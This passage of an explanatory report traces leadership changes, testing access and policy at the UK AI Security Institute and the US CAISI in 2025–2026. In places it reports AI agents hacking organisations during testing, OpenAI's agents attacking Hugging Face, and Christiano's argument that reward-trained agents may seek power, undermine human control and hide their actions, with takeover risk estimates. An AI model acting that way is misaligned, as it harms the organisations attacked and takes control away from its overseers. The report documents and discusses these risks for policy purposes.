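- Ilott was to lead a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported on 10 August. It is a different body from the 2023 taskforce that became the institute.
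- Beaumont returned to GCHQ after less than a year. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) names his replacement as Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser on AI and technology who had helped to establish the institute. He had also founded a start-up, Look After My Bills.
- Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, describes a career civil servant who worked on COVID-19 and on housing Ukrainian refugees. He was "Head of Safety" in the 2023 taskforce and later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams.
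- Leung stepped back at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to Ilott's taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

| Post | July 2024 | October 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
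| Director | Oliver Ilott, civil servant | Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ (interim) | Henry de Zoete, government adviser and entrepreneur |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI | Leung, also the Prime Minister's adviser | No known successor |
| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving (as research director) | Irving | No known successor |
| Research director for social effects | Chris Summerfield, Oxford | Summerfield | Summerfield, as of June |
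| Chair | Ian Hogarth, investor | Hogarth | Hogarth, as of July, with Leung as vice-chair |

The government does not appear to have named a new chief scientist. DSIT had advertised for a chief research officer, who may have been meant to cover much of Irving's job, though no public document connects the two posts. In September the Cabinet Office promised a new AI adviser for the Prime Minister "in due course" and did not mention a new chief technology officer.

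Job titles are a poor guide to who belongs to the safety community. Burnikell had been a head of safety, but his biography lists no post at an alignment nonprofit, a company laboratory or an effective-altruist organisation. Konstantin Sietzy, a deputy director who runs one of the institute's research units, is another example. According to AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy*, he spent almost ten years at McKinsey working on health security, briefly helped to set up the safety unit at the EU's AI Office, and sits on the boards of several nonprofits in AI security and global health. The biography doesn't name those nonprofits, so it is unclear from it whether he has a tie to the safety community.

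With Leung and Irving in advisory roles, nobody in the institute's known full-time top leadership had come from an AI company's alignment or governance team. That may change when the vacancies are filled. The alignment and control teams had their own leaders, about whom much less is public. It is hard to argue that security officials had taken over from safety researchers, because Beaumont returned to GCHQ and the new director came from neither group.

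### Did the government have more room to act?

In May 2026 there was good evidence for Irving's claim. Anthropic had announced its Mythos model in April but did not release it to the public because it might find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. The Trump administration was also considering rules for vetting models that were somewhat like the British approach.

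In September that access came into doubt. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. In a letter that month, the institute disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," he said about how permanent any arrangement could be.

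Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports more bluntly that the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States. By either account, the British institute's most valuable asset depended on decisions in Washington and at American companies. Irving's claim that the room for action had grown was reasonable when he wrote his essay, before this happened, but the episode shows how quickly that room could shrink again.

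Narayan's October plans expanded the institute's domestic role. It would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department on containing incidents involving AI agents, after several cases in which models had hacked organisations during testing. The government also planned to amend its cyber security bill to cover "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Loss of control had mostly been a subject for alignment researchers two years earlier, but by late 2026 ministers were treating it as part of cyber security.

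The new funding fits the same pattern. The extra £120m in the October Budget equals almost two years of the institute's £66m annual funding. 10 Downing Street described a larger £500m package, which probably includes the £120m, for cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that the government cited cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled" threats, and that the package includes £100m for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. Ministers did not say how much of the new money would go to alignment, and the institute had already said another round of alignment grants was unlikely that year.

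The strongest evidence that the institute's advice reached the top of government came on 30 November, when De Zoete and Burnikell published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) and Burnham cited it to a parliamentary committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Though "highly uncertain", they believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

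Irving had made much the same point about safety techniques when he joined, and now a former entrepreneur and a career civil servant were making it. They may have taken it from their research staff, or the year's incidents may have persuaded them, or both.

Burnham responded with a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, both announced in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions a few days earlier, which Burnham said had involved AI tools. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both to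 get the Prime Minister "truly exercised" about AI.

The companies' cooperation remained voluntary, so Burnham could only ask them to be transparent and offer the institute's help with independent evaluation of their models.

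## What happened to safety researchers at the US institute under the second Trump administration?

Paul Christiano, the best-known alignment researcher in the American government, kept his post when Donald Trump returned to office and still worked at the centre in September 2026. The Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, another alignment researcher, to run the centre, but he lasted four days. By November 2026 the centre had lost three directors since the change of government. It was no longer allowed to publish its assessments of models and had lost much of its influence over government decisions about models. Its staff kept testing models, and members of both parties in Congress tried to increase its funding and establish it in law.

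### The first months and the new name

Within days of taking office in January 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, as Hendrix recounts in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026). The order had given the institute many of its duties. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. She had helped shape the order as an adviser to Biden and would probably have left whatever the institute studied, so her departure is weak evidence of how the new administration regarded safety researchers.

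Later that month, news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss many of its probationary employees, recent hires whom a federal agency can dismiss more easily than established staff. The institute was fifteen months old, so much of its team was probably in this group, whatever their views on AI. It is unclear how many people the institute lost.

The losses at NIST that year went well beyond AI. Lawfare particularly objected to losing officials who knew how to carry out the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. It also noted that Walter Copan, NIST's director in Trump's first term, had asked Congress to invest substantially in the agency. This looks like a general reduction that happened to endanger a young institute, and there is no good evidence that it targeted alignment researchers.

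Howard Lutnick was more pointed when he announced the institute's new name on 3 June 2025 (ASME, *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*). He described the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of his statement (U.S. Department of Commerce, *AI Safety Institute*). He complained that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute had never been able to limit them, since companies could ignore its guidance.

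The new instructions were less hostile than the rhetoric. The U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to develop evaluation methods and conduct assessments with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. In 2024 the department had given Christiano a similar job, testing frontier models for abilities that mattered to national security. The new instructions did not mention loss of control, but neither had the institute's own earlier guidance.

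### Collin Burns's four days

Burns had done alignment research at OpenAI, where he was the lead author of a 2023 study of "weak-to-strong generalisation", which asks whether people could train a system more capable than they are. Nobody could test that directly, so Burns and his colleagues used a small model in place of people and trained a larger model on its imperfect answers. The larger model often outperformed the small one, though it usually fell short of what it could do after training on correct answers. Debate is also meant for situations where people have to train a system more capable than they are.

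He later moved to Anthropic. Mitchell and Transformer both call him a former Anthropic researcher but don't say what he worked on there, so the OpenAI study is the clearest evidence of his field. Transformer also describes him as "highly respected".

Biden's Commerce Department had put a lawyer from the White House in charge of the institute, with a safety researcher below her. In April 2026 Trump's Commerce Department chose a safety researcher for the top job, so at least some officials there did not consider that background disqualifying.

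Accounts differ on how Burns lost the job. According to MeriTalk's summary, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign, and that the White House had removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said the department had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork and briefings for new employees.

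These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Onboarding can take up an employee's first days, so on his fourth day Burns could have been both the director and still "onboarding". Mitchell's article also carries a note that an earlier version had said Burns would leave the centre, which implies that he had already joined it. The accounts do disagree about who made the decision and why, but the department offered no reason to compare with the one the Post gave.

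The Post's version fits other events at the time. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply chain risk. But the hostility was not uniform, since Axios had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Transformer later wrote that the move was "attributed in part" to antipathy towards Anthropic, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that "many believe" this was the cause. These accounts may not be independent confirmation, because both may depend on the Post's reporting. The Post's explanation is the more probable one, but nobody in the administration has confirmed it on the record.

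Few people know how to evaluate the most capable models, and many of them learned at a handful of companies. If the centre did lose its director because the White House is quarrelling with his former employer, recruiting from those companies will be harder, since the next quarrel may be with a different one.

### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

Fall had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A Commerce spokesman said he would bring the "scientific leadership" needed to keep America ahead in evaluating frontier models. Neither that statement nor press coverage of his appointment mentions a post in AI safety, so the centre had replaced an alignment researcher with a science administrator.

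Fall resigned on 20 July 2026, about three months later. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department mentioned no time limit in April, when it announced Fall as "the next Director". Raman was sworn in on 30 June, so he had at most three weeks to review candidates unless he began before he took office. The department gave no reason for the departure, according to Quartz (2026), and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment.

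Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while continuing to run all of NIST. The department expected to announce a permanent successor within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head and had "experienced departures", but did not say who had left or how many. No permanent appointment appears to have followed that month.

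### Why the centre stopped publishing assessments

The centre lost much of its standing during Fall's short tenure. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave work much like the centre's own to other agencies. According to a letter reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and of the government's cybersecurity agency were to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. They would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

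The order also invited companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had reportedly proposed 90 days.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of these officials. The instruction came amid worry that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did.

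The administration could have kept the dangerous details classified and let the centre publish the rest. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a hospital network might help attackers. But the institute's earlier reports mostly gave scores on public benchmarks and comparisons between models, which would help a hacker very little. British testers, whose government also worries about cyberattacks, had published their findings on Mythos within a week of its announcement.

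The pause also outlasted the reason officials had reportedly given for it. By early August the White House had finished the testing framework required by the June order, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. Three months later the Associated Press found that the centre had still not resumed its reports.

Members of both parties objected, mostly because of China. Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, on 30 June. He argued that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that open findings were useful to researchers and developers. Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August about the centre's lack of a permanent leader and the end of its reports on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Neither man relied on the danger of losing control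 of AI in the published part of his arguments, so the reports had evidently gained supporters with no connection to the safety community.

Publishing had been one of the few ways researchers at the centre could have influence without depending on an official's goodwill. It was also the best protection against the suspicion of bias that surrounded Christiano's appointment in 2024. Without new reports, his critics and defenders cannot check the centre's recent work.

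### The dispute over Mythos and Fable

The centre's weak position became obvious within days. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched the models off for all customers. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards, but that the method was narrow and the risks were no different from those of other models on the market.

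The centre's staff had been assessing since 2024 how serious models' weaknesses are and whether other models share them. They seem to have tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline, and they briefed Fall on its abilities. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a contest for influence among people close to the President. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had prompted the order by raising concerns with the White House. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was Amazon's point of contact, although he did not oversee AI testing. Lutnick signed the letter, then discussed access to the models at the G7 summit while Fall held technical meetings in Washington.

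Some of the causes had nothing to do with testing. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier. The White House said it had learned that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source familiar with the administration's thinking also complained that Anthropic did not know how to talk to the administration.

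The centre may have mattered more when the department lifted the controls, about two weeks later. Commerce teams led the technical discussions about the weakness, joined by the NSA, the White House science office, Cairncross and the Treasury's chief information officer, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (quoted in Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

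That is a striking endorsement, but it comes from the company whose model was under review. The reports had been stopped, so the centre could not publish its assessment and the developer was left to describe the findings. Nobody outside government could see how many attacks the centre's researchers had tried or what reservations they had.

By August the rules for future cases were secret too, because the White House showed its new framework only to companies that had signed up. According to press reports, the framework exempted models whose parameters anyone can download, and it encouraged companies to wait until a model was close to release before sharing it. Once they had shared it, their own employees could no longer use it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out that this could push companies to use earlier and less safe versions internally. Alignment researchers already worry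 a lot about internal use. Transformer reported in July that the centre would play a "crucial" role in the new arrangements, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the framework is unpublished.

### Reporting to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of continuing conversations and wanted to protect current employees. The AP did not name the office or say what staff would report on or how often.

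The centre never had much independence, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. It had no statute of its own, and its staff answered through the director of NIST to a cabinet secretary whom the President can dismiss. An informal channel to the White House would let political staff speak to the testers without going through NIST, probably with less of a written record, but it would not remove any legal protection.

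Critics told the Associated Press that this could politicise decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might soften findings out of deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, saw a broader attempt to treat model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this would sideline consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

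Others think that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They can point to the dispute over Mythos, because the people who decided it had influence with the President and the centre did not. The British institute had also moved closer to power in 2026, when it joined the Cabinet Office, and in November a warning from its leaders helped persuade the Prime Minister to act.

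But the British warning was a public letter, which Parliament and the press could read. In Washington, the White House had reportedly removed one director and helped to end the publication of assessments before it began working more closely with the staff. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research organisation, argued in August that secrecy would be the default while power over AI stayed in the White House. Working closely with the White House would probably help the centre if it could also publish. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are acting on its advice or influencing what it says.

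The centre also has new competition for the President's attention. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice-chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and names nobody from the centre or NIST among the other members. The group has 120 days to report. Its charter reportedly proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. That information would be valuable to the centre's researchers if the group shared it with them.

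### What survived

Model testing and research continued as they had under Biden, two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer in July. The centre reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, although the Commerce Department then removed a section about them from its website without explanation. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also continued, in a renegotiated form that reflects Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies said they wanted a stronger centre, and OpenAI publicly called for one about a week before the Journal reported the order to stop publishing.

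The centre also kept much of its expertise. Transformer wrote in July that many people considered its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and named Christiano, still head of AI safety, as an example. His appointment had reportedly led to threats of resignation in 2024, but by July he had held the post for more than two years, about a year and a half of that under Trump. According to the Post, the administration removed Burns over his former employer, yet it kept Christiano, who had once helped to oversee the same company. Christiano may have attracted less attention because he had worked for the government since 2024 and held a less prominent post.

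### Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board

On 9 September 2026 Christiano publicly explained why he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which is chaired by Zico Kolter and oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. The foundation described him as a senior technical adviser at the government centre, whereas Transformer had called him head of AI safety in July. It is unclear whether his government job changed because of the board seat or had already changed.

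Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he now saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The first concerns speed. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. After that point, each improvement in training would produce more and better automated researchers, which could find further improvements. He considered the evidence very uncertain, because diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power could slow the process. But if the feedback was strong enough, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in the almost ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. He believed the result would be superintelligent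 systems.

The second part is about the goals such systems would have. Companies train AI agents to maximize reward. In theory, an agent trained this way might learn to seek power, undermine human control and hide its actions, because doing so helps it get reward or something close to it. Christiano thought the recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. Rapid progress would increase the danger, because alignment would become harder just as the consequences of failure became worse. If people built superintelligence without much better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die.

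He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warned that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. Together they imply a risk of between 5% and 6% in each of the second and third years. In 2023 he had also given a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, but without giving a date. The two questions are not identical, and an AI takeover is only one way to describe a loss of control. Still, he seems to have concluded that much of the danger he had not dated in 2023 could arrive by 2029.

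He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that domestic and international coordination was necessary, but that developers could do a lot on their own, such as slowing down when necessary, sharing evidence about risks and working towards common standards. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He asked people not to read his decision as an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and to judge every developer by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

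This warning was far stronger than anything the American centre had published, and Christiano gave it as a private person, in his own newsletter. The centre's instructions to study "demonstrable" risks would have made the warning difficult to publish there, even if officials had let the centre resume its reports.

### What the recusal costs

According to a footnote in the foundation's announcement, Christiano, in his role as a government adviser, will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. Excluding him only from tests of OpenAI's models would not have been enough, because evaluators usually score a new model against its rivals, as the American and British institutes did when they compared OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude. A board member who helped test an Anthropic or Google model would therefore also help judge how well OpenAI's products compared.

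The wide recusal is the right response to the conflict of interest, but it keeps him from the testing work the government hired him to do. He can presumably still advise on general subjects like preparing for incidents or reducing the risks that tests have revealed. It is unclear from the footnote whether "model evaluations" includes testing methods as well as the tests themselves. If it does, he would also have to stay out of work like the centre's November draft on measuring uplift.

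The ban on OpenAI matters may be almost as damaging. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that the "loss of control" in the incident underlined how urgent the centre's mission was. The attack was the year's clearest example of the danger Christiano had studied for most of his career, but he can no longer advise the government on it. He can still work on the problem from OpenAI's side, through the committee.

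When he entered government in 2024, he resolved a similar conflict by leaving the trust that helps govern Anthropic. In 2026 he joined the board of the charity that controls OpenAI and kept his government post. His recusal limits what he works on, but he keeps his knowledge of the government's plans and OpenAI's. The arrangement could still be better for the government than losing him altogether. That depends on how much useful advice he can give without covering evaluations or OpenAI, which neither the centre's critics nor its supporters can easily measure.

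### Bills to put the centre on a legal footing

Congress could protect the centre from some of this by writing its duties into law. Obernolte sponsored the bill that got furthest, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which the House science committee approved unanimously in late June 2026. He also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

| Bill | Yearly funding | Place in government | Main duties |
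|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20m | NIST, with a study of moving it | Those it already has |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100m | Commerce Department, outside NIST | Also licensing and overseeing independent organisations that audit models |

Under the larger bill, frontier developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. That would still turn the centre from a tester that companies cooperate with by choice into something closer to a regulator. Some members of the science committee have considered moving it from the Commerce Department to the Departments of Energy, State or War. They reason that Commerce's purpose of promoting economic growth may conflict with a duty to find faults in American products. The Energy Department already has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

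Obernolte thought the centre needed close to $100m a year, but two reports differ on what happened when he tried to add that sum to the smaller bill. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he offered an amendment at the committee's session and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact need. Transformer's sources said that a rule against exceeding the appropriators' ceiling, then $20m, had stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The reports may describe different amendments, or the rule may have been the practical reason he withdrew his. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, who had signed the 2023 letter questioning NIST's plans for AI safety research, said she would have supported the increase.

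Kratsios told the committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that people able to test advanced models can earn far more in private companies, and that the government had to attract them for "tours of duty". Three weeks earlier, Budd had asked him to let the centre publish again. The White House was therefore willing to support the centre's budget while keeping its findings private.

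Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the smaller bill to let the centre do roughly what it already did, "but maybe a little bit better". He also thought a frightening incident might suddenly create interest in a much stronger body. The attack on Hugging Face became public soon afterwards, and at least one of the main bills was still being redrafted on 1 December.

A statute would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the centre, and a steadier budget might help it keep its researchers. But the published accounts of the smaller bill do not mention a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish assessments. Without those provisions, the White House could still remove a director, as it did Collin Burns, and withhold the centre's findings.
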